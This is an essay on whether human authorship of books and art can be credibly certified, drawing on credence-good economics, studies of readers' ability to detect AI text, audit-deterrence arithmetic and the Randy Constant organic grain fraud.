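# Can Human Authorship Be Certified? Labels for a Quality Buyers Cannot Check

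## Goods whose quality buyers cannot check

A human-authorship label is a mark on a book, song or picture indicating that a person, not an AI system, made it. Authors' groups and private companies now issue such labels. Each label rests on a human-authorship claim, a seller's statement that a person produced the work or its text, which the buyer usually cannot test. Buyers faced the same problem with other goods long before AI. They cannot taste whether a farmer sprayed his wheat, or see from a tin of tuna how the crew caught the fish. Economists have studied such markets since about 1970.

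### Search, experience and credence

The usual classification starts with the economist Phillip Nelson, who in 1970 sorted the qualities of goods by when a buyer can discover them. Buyers can judge a search good before they pay, the standard example being clothes, which they can feel and try on. They can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by using it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality ordinary use never reveals. Its example was the removal of an appendix, which is worth having only if the appendix is diseased. A patient who recovers well cannot tell from how he feels whether it was.

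A credence good has a quality that the buyer cannot check before purchase or after use, though someone else may be able to. A pathologist could examine the appendix, for example. Under Darby and Karni's definition, judging the quality requires additional, costly information, but the definition doesn't specify who will pay for that information or why the buyer should believe it.

One product can have qualities of every sort. A reader sees a novel's length and price in the shop, learns whether the story is good by reading it, and may finish it without knowing who or what wrote it.

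### How bad goods drive out good ones

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where a "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Since buyers cannot tell a good car from a lemon, both sell at the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on offer. Owners of good cars would get less than their cars are worth, so they tend to keep them. This lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out as well.

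In Akerlof's example, buyers' inability to check quality stops trade entirely. Suppose the quality of cars, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers see only the price, *p*. Owners sell only if their cars are worth *p* or less to them, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A buyer values such a car at 1.5 × *p*/2, or three quarters of *p*, and so won't pay *p*. Cutting the price does not help, because the better cars leave the market and the average remaining car is still worth only three quarters of the new price to a buyer. No cars are sold at any price, although trade would have created half a unit of value per car on average. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business that never takes place, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

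The same thing could happen to books. Suppose, with invented numbers, that readers would pay $10 for a novel by a person and $4 for one by a machine, and believe that half the novels on sale are by people. They will pay about $7 for any of them. An author who needs $8 a copy stops writing, machine-made novels take over the market, and the price falls to $4. Readers who would have paid $10 then can't get a book that its author would have sold for $8.

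The lemons problem arises only if readers care about authorship. If they just want a good read, human authors face low-priced competition, but a label won't help them. De Cooman makes this point about buyers of pictures in *The Economic Consequences of Generative AI on the Art Market*, and also gives an example where origin accounted for nearly all of the price. The painting *Salvator Mundi* sold for about $60 in the 1950s as a copy by a student of Leonardo da Vinci, and for $450.3 million in 2017 as a Leonardo.

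Self-published fiction on Amazon is close to a market without labels. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used detection software on 14,419 genre novels on sale between 2023 and 2026 and matched them to sales records. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Over the period, the number of titles with sales in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per title fell by more than half. Books with no detected AI text lost the most ground in the genres where AI had spread furthest. This fits Akerlof's argument but does not prove it, because a flood of cheap novels would reduce authors' earnings even if every cover stated truthfully who wrote the book.

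Akerlof also listed institutions that keep real markets working, among them guarantees, brand names, chain restaurants and the licensing of doctors. A brand name works because disappointed customers can stop buying. This suits used cars, whose owners learn within months whether they bought a bad one, but it does much less for credence goods, whose buyers never find out. A novelist's name is a kind of brand, but readers mostly rely on it to predict whether they will enjoy a book, and enjoyment is a poor guide to authorship. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 trained writers competed with three AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. The 131 lay judges, who did not know which texts were AI-generated, consistently preferred the AI's.

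### Repairs and labels

Economists use the term credence good for two different situations. The older literature is mostly about experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the cure. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, give the example of a car with a leaking cooler. The mechanic can replace a gasket when the car needs a new cooler, replace the cooler when a gasket would have been enough, or replace a gasket and bill for a cooler. In one study they review, undercover customers visited garages, and more than half of the repairs were unnecessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, write that the customer's concern does not disappear even after payment of the bill.

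A buyer of organic grain, by contrast, knows what she wants without a diagnosis. She wants grain from an unsprayed field, but she cannot tell whether she got it, even from the bread. *Contesting fake news* (Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2025) calls such products "label credence goods", because a label has to carry the information that the product does not. Human authorship belongs in this category, since a reader who wants a novel by a person knows what she wants and lacks only a reason to believe what the cover says.

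The difference matters for remedies. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran a laboratory market for expert services with 936 participants. Liability helped most, meaning a rule that the seller must provide a repair good enough to solve the customer's problem. Letting customers verify which repair they had received did little, and so did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers still provided too little. Such liability depends on a visible failure, such as a car that still leaks, and bread made from sprayed wheat shows the buyer no such failure. For a label good, the seller has to be liable for the truth of a statement, and somebody has to find out whether it was true.

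The idea that label goods need no expert has to be qualified, because somebody must decide which hidden attribute deserves a label, as Sheldon (2016) points out in *Certification Mechanisms for Credence Attributes of Foods*. For tuna, the industry, the US government and environmental groups debated this and settled on the protection of dolphins. Human authorship needs a similar decision because much writing is mixed. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, separate a document's ideas from its prose, and a person or a machine can supply either. A buyer who reads "human-made" on a cover may have no view on whether a book qualifies if a person devised the plot and a machine wrote the sentences, or may have a strong view that the certifier does not share.

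### Can readers recognise AI writing?

This all assumes that readers cannot tell whether a person wrote a text. If they could tell by reading it, authorship would be an experience quality, meaning one that buyers can judge after use, and disappointed readers would do most of the policing.

The broadest evidence comes from *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. People mostly scored near chance at telling AI from human work. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were clearly above 50%. One came from a study in which 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. The other came from a study of conversation with only 21 participants. The women taking part were 85% accurate when they knew beforehand that they might be chatting with an AI, and 52% accurate when they did not.

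The figure of two out of 24 slightly understates how well people can recognise AI text. Ramos calculated the margins of error from the number of judges, so a tiny panel's result is inconclusive even if its score is perfect. This applies to two expert poets who both spotted the AI poem, and to two raters of applications to a physical therapy programme, who recognised AI statements 97% and 99% of the time. Still, the larger samples are not encouraging. In one study, 600 online workers could not tell AI text from human text. The readers in the Hungarian study, who were probably the closest to the position of someone reading a novel, were wrong one time in three.

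*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites six earlier experiments with similar results. Their 4,600 participants judged whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI, and were right 50 to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%, even though the AI text came from GPT-3, a model from 2020.

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for news. In 2,318 judgments, 1,054 people rated items on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human, and average ratings for human and machine text hardly differed. This study deserves less weight than its size suggests. About 98% of the items were machine-made, which leaves very little human text for comparison, and the newest model was GPT-4o, released in 2024. The reported figures are also inconsistent. According to the paper, each participant rated at least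 five items, but 1,054 people would then have produced more than 5,000 judgments.

Unlike ordinary readers, people who often use AI for writing can recognize AI text very well, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired annotators to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half written by journalists and half by AI models working from the same headlines. Four annotators who did not use AI for writing were close to guessing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. A fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Paraphrasing the AI articles did not fool them as a group, and neither did asking the model to write more like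 a human.

The five readers' majority vote was much more reliable than their individual judgments. One reader caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the test, and none of those written to sound human. Another wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles as AI-written in the round that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models tested are also old now, and the readers relied heavily on words that AI models often used, such as "testament" and "crucial". Such word choices change from one release to the next. *StoryScope* (2026) notes that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than earlier models, and cites work in which extra training on human style cut the detection rate for AI creative writing from 97% to 3%.

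Recent AI fiction can still be detected. *StoryScope* compared human stories with stories by five AI models, written to the same 10,272 prompts, and trained a classifier on narrative choices alone. Even after editing had removed differences of style, the classifier separated the two groups well, scoring 93.9% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. People could perhaps learn to notice the same differences, though the experiment did not test that. Detection software has kept up with AI writing, and Desai and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Carbon catches 97% of fully AI-written documents while almost never mislabeling human writing.

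Suppose, then, that a few people can tell whether a human wrote a book and most buyers cannot. Authorship remains a credence quality for most buyers, but a seller who lies runs some risk of exposure. How much that protects buyers depends on whether the experts' knowledge reaches them, and the evidence on this is discouraging. Russell and colleagues asked their annotators to rate their confidence from one to five. The frequent users averaged 4.39 in the first round, and the people who were guessing averaged 4.03. A buyer listening to both would have had trouble telling from their confidence whom to believe.

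Amazon reviews show buyers' confusion about AI authorship. Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers and found that reviewers suspected AI authorship in 4.4% of the reviews. For books about generative AI, the share was 35.1%. Some reviewers had concrete grounds, such as an author who did not seem to exist or chatbot replies pasted into the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing. The book that drew the most suspicion had 4.1 stars, even though half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

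Scattered experts do not protect the market very well. They could do more if someone found them, tested them and staked a reputation on their verdicts. Akerlof saw that this could be a business, since a merchant who can recognise good cars and guarantee them earns part of the gap between what owners will accept and what buyers will pay. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. At that rate, a panel of five would cost at least $900 for a novel of 90,000 words, though reading one chapter might be enough.

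### Three ways of backing a label

The cheapest kind of label relies on self-declaration, where the seller makes the claim, perhaps by ticking a box or signing a form, and nobody else tests it before the label goes on. The claim can still be some evidence of authorship where the likely penalty for lying outweighs the gain, since many people dislike lying and a court or publisher can hold a signed statement against the signer. De Cooman is sceptical, arguing that disclosure based on goodwill alone is not a credible signal when buyers cannot tell the products apart. That seems right for anonymous sellers, who can open a new account under a new name, but too harsh for an established novelist with a career to lose.

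In third-party certification, a certifier that is neither the seller nor the buyer writes a standard, grants a label to sellers who meet it, and is responsible for what the label means. It may send a third-party auditor, an inspector independent of buyer and seller, to check. The label is often a certification mark, a kind of trademark that its owner licenses to others for goods that meet the standard. The owner can sue people who use it without permission. In a model that Sheldon describes, only the low-quality product survives when buyers cannot see quality, and a trustworthy label lets a high-quality producer enter. But if entering the market costs nothing, the label lets both producers raise their prices, and poorer customers pay more for the low-quality product. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated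 Markets*, draw on Darby and Karni to predict that certifiers appear when sellers claim much more than buyers can verify, the market is large enough to cover the fixed costs of certification, and buyers can coordinate. They think all three conditions now hold for human-made work. The coordination is doubtful, since readers are scattered and most buy one book at a time.

The state can go further than a private certifier because it can bind sellers who never asked for a label. It can reserve a word for goods that meet a legal standard, punish misuse, or make disclosure compulsory, as the United States did for nutrition with a law that took effect in 1994. Akerlof's example was India, where a 1963 act put about 85% of exports under some form of quality control. For AI, a legislature can police the claim "human-made", or it can leave human authors alone and require AI companies to put a watermark,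 a machine-readable signal, into whatever their systems generate. Even with these powers, a ministry would have to check whether a particular novel is human work in much the same way as a private auditor.

A label is harder to check when it describes how a product was made than when it describes what the product contains. A laboratory can buy a packet of food, measure the protein and compare the result with the label. It needs no help from the manufacturer, and a rival laboratory can repeat the test. But testing the tuna in a tin can't show whether the boat that caught it spared the dolphins. An inspector has to be on board at the time or trust records kept by people who have an interest in what they show.

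Writing is a mixed case, since a machine's prose often leaves traces in the finished text. But the traces are weak evidence of who thought of the plot, and they fade when somebody trains a model to hide them. A certifier that wants stronger evidence has to ask for process evidence, meaning drafts, notes, contracts or typing logs. De Cooman observes that a painter can film herself at work, but that film of a novelist typing would prove nothing. The novelist might be copying from another screen. Drafts are better evidence, but the author supplies them, and a model can write a rough draft as easily as a finished one.

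## What a false human-made claim earns and what deters it

A novelist could get a model to write her rough drafts, but she would bother only if the label increased her revenue. The premium is the extra revenue a seller earns because buyers believe a label. An honest author spends part of it on proof, while a cheat weighs it against the risk of exposure.

### What buyers pay for human origin

Most of the evidence is about ratings rather than purchases. The largest set comes from *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026), which reports 16 experiments with 27,491 participants. In the first experiment, described in the online appendix, 1,342 Americans each read one of six poems by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers that ChatGPT had written the poem and the rest that a poet had. Everyone then rated its quality, its creativity and their own enjoyment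 from 1 to 7. Across all the experiments, attributing a text to AI lowered its ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. A story that would have scored 5 out of 7 loses about 0.3 of a point.

The penalty is small, but the researchers had great trouble reducing it. Their early paper *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023) found it for emotional first-person poems but not for short stories, which suggested that readers mind only when a text is supposed to express the writer's feelings. Later experiments did not support this, because readers marked down prose as well and rated the quality and creativity of first-person stories no more harshly than those of third-person ones. Giving the AI a name and a face did not reduce the penalty. Readers also penalized a text about equally whether they thought AI had helped a human author or had done most of the writing.

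It is much less clear that readers pay less for AI writing. In one of the 16 experiments, participants could give up a $0.10 bonus to read another sample, and the attribution did not affect how many did, though ten cents is too small a sum to test this well. Abel and Johnson, in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, got a similar result from 654 people who read part of a short story labelled as human or AI work, then chose how much money they would pay and how much work they would do to finish it. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story, but it did not change how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to read the ending. Yet about 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI writing, a contrast Porter (2025) reports in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* Surveys that ask people whether they value human work should therefore be treated as weak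 evidence of what they would pay.

*Creative destruction* (2026) describes an experimental market in which people and an AI system designed games for paying consumers. The consumers preferred the AI's games, even when the researchers made it very clear that no person had helped make them.

*Art and the machine* (Mandel and Imas, 2026) used a type of auction in which bidders do best by bidding what a work is worth to them. According to McGurk and Khachaturov, people bid less for art they believed involved AI, and a work lost much of its value even when the involvement was slight. If readers feel the same way about novels, an author who used AI for one chapter loses much of the premium for human authorship by admitting it. She is also harder to catch than someone who had a machine write the whole book, so light users have the strongest reason to hide it.

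Lane, Pickard, Walker and Heinrich took up the same question in *A Silver Lining?*, a working paper of July 2026. Their plan, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), describes an online auction of art prints and of mugs printed with haiku. About 1,000 bidders each have £12 to spend and bid on ten items. Each bidder sees either all human work or all AI work, and knows which. The highest of four bidders wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. The team first tests the items on other people and keeps those whose origin is hard to guess. The sample is large enough to detect a difference of roughly 60 pence in the average bid. In their plan, the researchers predicted lower bids for AI work in both categories, although three of them had titled their earlier laboratory paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*.

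Nearly all of these experiments compare a human label with an AI label, but most of the books next to a certified novel have neither. A human label may add much less value when the alternative is no label than when it is an AI label. Research by C. Blaine Horton Jr. and Sheena Iyengar, as described by Columbia Business School, suggests that this is so. In one exercise, people valued art 62% lower when it had an AI label, but a human label raised a work's value only when the work appeared beside AI-labelled art.

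A likely reason is that people assume a person made whatever they like. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, 2026) analyzed a public test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human work and named a favourite. They tended to believe that their favourite was human-made whether or not it was. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third chose an AI picture that they thought a person had made. A reader who loved a novel probably assumes that a person wrote it, so an AI label would be news to her but a certificate of human authorship would not. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement report in ProMarket (2026) that listeners enjoyed AI songs, and even preferred them, until they learned that AI had made them. A human-authorship label should therefore earn more in a market where AI work must also be labelled.

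None of these studies measures sales of certified books, the figure an author would want before paying for a certificate. Sales in other markets are hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) reports that AI-made apps were less popular than others in one online marketplace, and the researcher Zhang offers two explanations. Developers who rely on AI may be less experienced and make worse apps, or customers may avoid AI products as such. Only the second would earn honest developers a premium for a label. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Goldberg and Lam studied an image marketplace that began to admit AI-generated art, but they examined how AI images compete with human ones, not what a certificate adds.

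On this evidence, the average reader would probably pay little or nothing extra for a certified novel, while some art buyers would pay a good deal. Even a small premium can attract fraud, because a machine-written novel costs almost nothing to produce and one seller can falsely label hundreds of them.

### When a label can be believed

McGurk and Khachaturov give a condition for a label to be informative:

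c_A > π > c_H

Here π is the premium, c_H is what an honest producer spends on proving that the work is human, and c_A is what it costs an AI producer to falsely claim human authorship. Human authors will want the label if the premium exceeds c_H, and AI producers will not use it if the premium is less than c_A. When both conditions hold, only human authors use the label, so buyers can tell the two kinds of seller apart. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

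Suppose a novel earns its author $4,000 and a human-made label would raise that by 5%, or $200. The $10 fee in the Authors Guild's certification scheme would leave her $190 of the increase. A $500 inspection of her drafts would cost more than the label brings in, so even an honest author would go without the label. Whatever proof the certifier demands, the label is informative only if a cheat expects to lose more than $200 by faking it.

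The weak point is c_A. McGurk and Khachaturov take it to be positive and say that it includes legal liability and damage to reputation. They also argue that logic partly guarantees the condition, since an AI product can't acquire a human-made label without making the claim false. This argument fails because a cover with a false claim looks the same as an honest one, and buyers pay the premium until somebody shows them the claim is false.

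The theory behind the condition is Spence's 1973 account of job-market signals, in which a degree can indicate ability because weaker students find it harder to earn. Ticking a box marked "human-authored", however, is equally easy for an honest author and a cheat. Some people dislike lying enough not to do it, but deterring the rest takes inspections and penalties. McGurk and Khachaturov partly concede this when they write that the equilibrium lasts only if verification keeps pace with mimicry. They expect the spread of AI to raise the premium and make lying easier, and both changes would make fraud more attractive.

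A seller can also get the label without quite lying. One way is to pay an artist to recreate an AI-generated picture, which TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* calls "human washing". An inspector who watched the artist at work would find nothing wrong, because a person really does make the picture. A novelist could similarly retype and rework a machine's draft. Whether the claim is false depends on how the certifier defines human authorship.

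Better imitation could also make more work for honest authors. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models people who try to prove their ability with something AI can help them produce, such as a cover letter, and with evidence AI can't easily replace, such as a supervised work trial. AI helps weaker applicants more, so stronger ones have to produce a more impressive letter to stand out, and the extra effort can exceed the effort AI saves them. Similarly, if a model can fake one draft, a certifier may ask for five, and every honest author would have to keep them.

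Vaccari also finds that more checking can leave the employer knowing less. When more hard evidence is required, the company selling AI assistance may switch from serving strong applicants to serving weak ones, and then everyone submits the same thing. The model is about ability, not authorship, so it shows only that this can happen. But a certifier that tightens its rules should not assume that AI companies won't respond.

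### How many audits it takes

Suppose that a false label brings a seller a gain *g*. The certifier audits any given title with probability *a*, an audit exposes a false claim with probability *d*, and exposure costs the seller *L*. A liar's expected loss is then *a* × *d* × *L*, and lying doesn't pay if

*a* × *d* × *L* ≥ *g*

The left-hand side is the cheat's expected cost, which McGurk and Khachaturov call c_A but don't explain. Dividing both sides by *d* × *L* gives *g* / (*d* × *L*), the lowest audit rate that deters cheating.

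Suppose a false label earns a seller $2,000, an audit catches half of the false claims it examines, and exposure costs the seller $10,000. For the expected penalty to match the gain, the certifier must audit 2,000 / (0.5 × 10,000) = 0.4, or 40% of titles. If each audit costs $500, auditing costs an average of $200 per title in the scheme. Suppose also that auditors wrongly judge 1% of the human work they examine to be AI-made. Among 5,000 honest titles, the certifier would then audit 2,000 and condemn 20 honest authors.

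The result depends heavily on *d*. With the other numbers unchanged:

| Chance that an audit exposes a false claim | Audit rate that deters | Audit cost per title | False positives among 5,000 honest titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | $111 | 11 |
| 50% | 40% | $200 | 20 |
| 25% | 80% | $400 | 40 |
| 20% | 100% | $500 | 50 |
| 10% | none is enough | – | – |

If an audit has less than a 20% chance of exposing a false claim, lying is profitable even if the certifier audits every book. At a 10% chance, the certifier would have to audit every book and double the penalty to $20,000 to make lying unprofitable.

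Several of these rows can apply to a single scheme, because *d* depends on how the seller cheated. The best detectors now catch nearly all fully machine-written documents, so a seller who passes one off as human-made belongs near the top of the table. An author who took her plot from a model but wrote the sentences herself belongs near the bottom. An audit rate high enough to deter the first seller may do nothing to deter the second.

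Doubling the penalty *L* halves the number of audits needed and cuts false positives from 20 to 10. But each of those ten authors now loses $20,000 instead of $10,000, so the total harm to honest authors is still $200,000, though fewer people bear it. Only more accurate audits or a good appeals process would reduce that total.

The formula also shows when auditing is worth its price to honest authors. Suppose that they pay for the audits through their fees and that a false positive costs them as much as exposure costs a cheat. Let *K* be the cost of an audit and *f* the chance of a false positive. An honest author expects to pay *a* × (*K* + *f* × *L*), and this has to be less than her premium. If she earns the same premium as the cheat and the certifier audits at the lowest rate that deters, the premium cancels out, and what remains is

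(*d* − *f*) × *L* > *K*

In the example the left side is 0.49 × $10,000 = $4,900, well above the $500 that an audit costs. So a label can work even if the premium is small. If the premium is only $100, a 2% audit rate is enough to deter cheating, and an honest author pays about $12 to earn her $100. A small penalty is a much bigger problem. If exposure costs a cheat only $1,000, the certifier has to audit 20% of titles to protect the same $100 premium, and each honest author pays $102, which is more than the label earns her.

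Deterrence is weak in open marketplaces, where anonymous sellers lose little from exposure. A contract that sets damages at $10,000 won't deter them if nobody can find them to collect. A certifier could require a deposit that sellers forfeit if caught cheating, but a deposit large enough to deter cheating would also shut out many honest beginners.

The formula assumes that sellers know the audit rate and lie whenever they expect to profit. Many people wouldn't lie for $2,000 at any audit rate, and others overestimate their chance of being caught, so a real scheme might need fewer audits than the formula implies. A scheme might also carry out fewer audits than it announces, especially if the sellers it audits are its paying customers.

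### Why some fraud survives

The penalty in the formula can be lost future sales rather than a fine. McCluskey (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Organic Foods*, concluded that a market for high-quality credence goods needs both repeat purchases and outside monitoring. The formula shows why neither is enough alone. An established novelist might save $3,000 worth of work by passing off one machine-written book as her own, but lose $50,000 in future sales if readers found out. If an audit has a half chance of catching a false claim, auditing 12% of her books is enough to deter her. Without audits or some other source of exposure, a false claim would not reduce her future sales. A seller who uses a disposable name has almost no future sales to lose.

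A larger premium therefore gives the established novelist more to lose in later years, and so a stronger reason to be honest, but for a seller who plans to disappear it only makes the fraud more profitable.

Hamilton and Zilberman's *Green markets, eco-certification, and equilibrium fraud* (2006) examines how a steady amount of fraud can persist even in a market where nobody is naive. With the invented prices from the lemons example, $10 for a human novel and $4 for a machine's, a perfectly trusted label is worth $6 a copy. Suppose that audits and penalties cost a cheat an expected $4.50 a copy. Cheating is profitable at first, so false labels spread, and readers trust the label less and pay less for it. When a quarter of labelled books are false, the label is worth three quarters of $6, or $4.50. Cheating then only breaks even, so fraud stops growing but doesn't disappear. Readers pay $8.50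 a copy and on average get what they pay for, but honest authors lose $1.50 a copy compared with what they would receive if readers could be sure.

The certifier could eliminate this fraud by raising the expected penalty to $6 a copy, but it may not want to, because tougher auditing costs money and, if it works, turns up no fraud. After a few years of clean reports, somebody will propose cutting the budget, and if the certifier agrees, cheating will be profitable again.

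In the laboratory market for repairs that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter ran, verifiability did little, though in theory it should have been as good a remedy as liability. Verifiability lets customers see which repair they got, but it removes the seller's reason to choose the wrong one only if he earns the same profit on either. That requires sellers to set their prices that way and customers to understand what the prices imply.

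For books, publishing an author's typing log would provide some verifiability, and a contract that makes her pay damages for a false claim would impose liability. The experiment suggests the contract would work better, since few readers would study a log and fewer would know what to look for. But liability is weaker here than in the repair market, because somebody has to prove that the claim was false. If the chance of proving it is one in a hundred, a $10,000 penalty deters about as well as a certain loss of $100.

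## The American organic grain fraud and the rules that followed

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain dealer from Chillicothe, Missouri, sold at least $142 million worth of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017. More than 90% of it was falsely labelled (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, 2019). The rules called for an inspection of his farms about once a year, so in the formula for deterrence, *a* × *d* × *L* ≥ *g*, the audit rate *a* was close to 100%. The penalty *L* was also large, because he risked a long prison sentence. But *d*, the chance that an audit would expose a false claim, was low.

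The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) sets the standard that Constant claimed to meet. It wrote the standard under a 1990 law, and it took effect in 2002. Organic farmers may not plant genetically modified seed, use synthetic fertilizers, or use most synthetic pesticides. USDA leaves most inspections to nearly 80 accredited certifiers, which the farmers hire and pay.

Most of Constant's grain fed chickens and cattle, whose meat was then sold as organic. The Associated Press's *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), which carries a Kansas City Star investigation, estimates that the grain was worth about half what buyers paid. The false label therefore brought in roughly $70 million.

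### A real farm with an impossible harvest

Constant farmed organically, at least at first. In 2001 he founded a company with Glen Borgerding, a crop consultant who handled the certification paperwork while Constant ran the fields in Missouri, Iowa and Nebraska. The company doubled its net worth every year until 2006, when growth stopped despite good yields. A lender withdrew and the partners separated. Some months later, a customer Borgerding didn't know phoned to finish some paperwork with Constant. Borgerding came to suspect the company's books had recorded only a third of what Constant sold as organic that year.

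The criminal case covers 2010 onward. Constant admitted buying ordinary grain and reselling it as his own organic crop, and mixing organic grain with ordinary grain. He also admitted that some of his certified fields had received banned chemicals. Three Nebraska farmers who supplied him received more than $10 million. John Burton, a Missouri farmer, sold Constant ordinary grain at above-market prices and also worked Constant's land, where he often sprayed chemicals he knew were banned (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, *Missouri Man Sentenced to Nearly Two Years in Prison for His Role*, 2019).

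Some of the land records were also false. Steven Whiteside, another supplier, signed a form stating that he owned or farmed land he had no connection to, and that nobody had used synthetic chemicals on it for three years. Constant co-signed the form to get the land certified, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Missouri man pleads guilty in huge organic fraud scheme* (2021).

In all, Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain, enough to fill about 3,600 rail cars. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of comparable organic corn grown in the United States and 8% of organic soybeans. The fraud was probably larger than the criminal case covered. The Star traced it to 2006 or 2007, and in a separate lawsuit Constant admitted to reselling millions of dollars' worth of ordinary corn that prosecutors had not included.

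By a rough calculation, Constant sold far more grain than his land could grow. KBIA's *Missouri Farmer Charged In $140M Organic Fraud Scheme* (2018) gives the period as seven and a half years, so he sold about 1.5 million bushels a year. If an organic field yields 100 bushels an acre, a round number for illustration, he would have needed 15,000 acres every year, but only 1,500 for the tenth of his sales that was genuine. Soybeans yield much less per acre than corn, so the true requirement was even higher. Anyone who knew both his acreage and his total sales could have seen that he was selling more than he could grow.

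### What inspectors and buyers saw

An organic inspector reads a farm's records, looks over its fields and buildings, and checks that the farmer is following the farm's written plan. At the time of Constant's fraud, inspectors usually gave days or weeks of notice and rarely tested the grain, according to The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019).

Constant's certifier was Quality Assurance International (QAI), one of the leading companies in the business. Maryann Kohl, a fellow farmer and friend of his, inspected him for QAI in 2007 or 2008. They drove hundreds of miles to see his land, and she found nothing wrong. The fields may well have been in good order, but she could not have learned about grain from other farms by touring them.

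She could have found out from the sales records, if they were complete. But a cheat can keep a second set of books. Neither QAI nor the prosecutors will say exactly how Constant fooled his inspectors. QAI's parent company says only that he "went to great lengths" to do it.

The fraud need not have been very sophisticated. A farm might have 1,000 certified acres that can grow 100,000 bushels. The farmer sells 100,000 bushels to each of ten buyers but shows his inspector only one sale, which matches the harvest. Each buyer has a valid certificate on file and has bought no more than the farm could grow. Nine tenths of the grain did not come from the certified acres, but nobody can detect this without adding up all ten buyers' purchases. Constant had at least ten customers, according to *Missouri farmer charged in $140M organic grain fraud scheme* (Zeeb, 2019).

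His buyers couldn't compare their purchases with the size of his farm, because a certificate usually listed a farm's crops but not its acres. A certificate for 40 acres of corn looked the same as one for 4,000. According to the National Organic Standards Board's *Oversight Improvements to Deter Fraud* (2022), inspectors checking companies that buy from many farms could usually confirm that each supplier held a certificate for the crop, but not that the supplier could have grown the amount it sold. The board, which advises USDA, considers this one of the points where the risk of fraud is highest.

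USDA also audits the certifiers, and it audited QAI twice during the fraud. The reports in USDA's *National Organic Program* (2025) list no new faults in 2014 and two in early 2017. QAI's certificates lacked some required wording, and it had not filed its current fee schedule. The auditors also accompanied QAI's inspectors on four visits, all announced in advance, to a handler, a beef processor, a citrus farm and a poultry business. Three months after the auditors left QAI's office, federal agents searched Constant's house. The auditors had checked whether QAI followed its procedures, which is weak evidence that those procedures could detect fraud.

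If each yearly inspection had had an independent 30% chance of exposing Constant, he would have had only an 8% chance of getting through seven of them. At 10%, his chance would have been 48%, so *d* was probably closer to 10% or below. This reasoning is somewhat biased against inspectors, because a fraud becomes famous only if they miss it for years. But other evidence also suggests that *d* was low. In 2010 USDA's inspector general reported that the department rarely followed up complaints, and that none of four certifiers it reviewed, which together oversaw 5,000 operations, tested crops for chemical residues.

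### A failed test and a rival's tip

The first clear warning came from a laboratory in 2007. A processor called Nevada Soy Products had made oil from a railcar of supposedly organic soybeans from Constant, and a customer's tests showed that the beans were genetically modified. Roseboro (2020), in *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*, writes that one sample contained 20% modified material. The laboratory's owner said at the time that either someone had mixed the beans by accident or someone was trying to make quick money. Constant denied doing anything wrong. The processor lost $100,000, and an investigation by Nevada's state certifier produced no result.

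According to the Associated Press, Constant learned from this and never again tried to pass off genetically modified grain as organic. Instead, he bought ordinary grain that was not genetically modified and sold that as organic. Such grain passes the test no matter how much a farmer has sprayed it.

Complaints also failed for years. OneCert, a rival certifier, filed several about Constant, and USDA ignored them or did not investigate them properly, according to Real Organic Project's *The Great Organic Food Fraud*. The project is a farmers' group with its own stricter label, so it benefits if the government's label looks bad, but USDA's inspector general had made much the same criticism.

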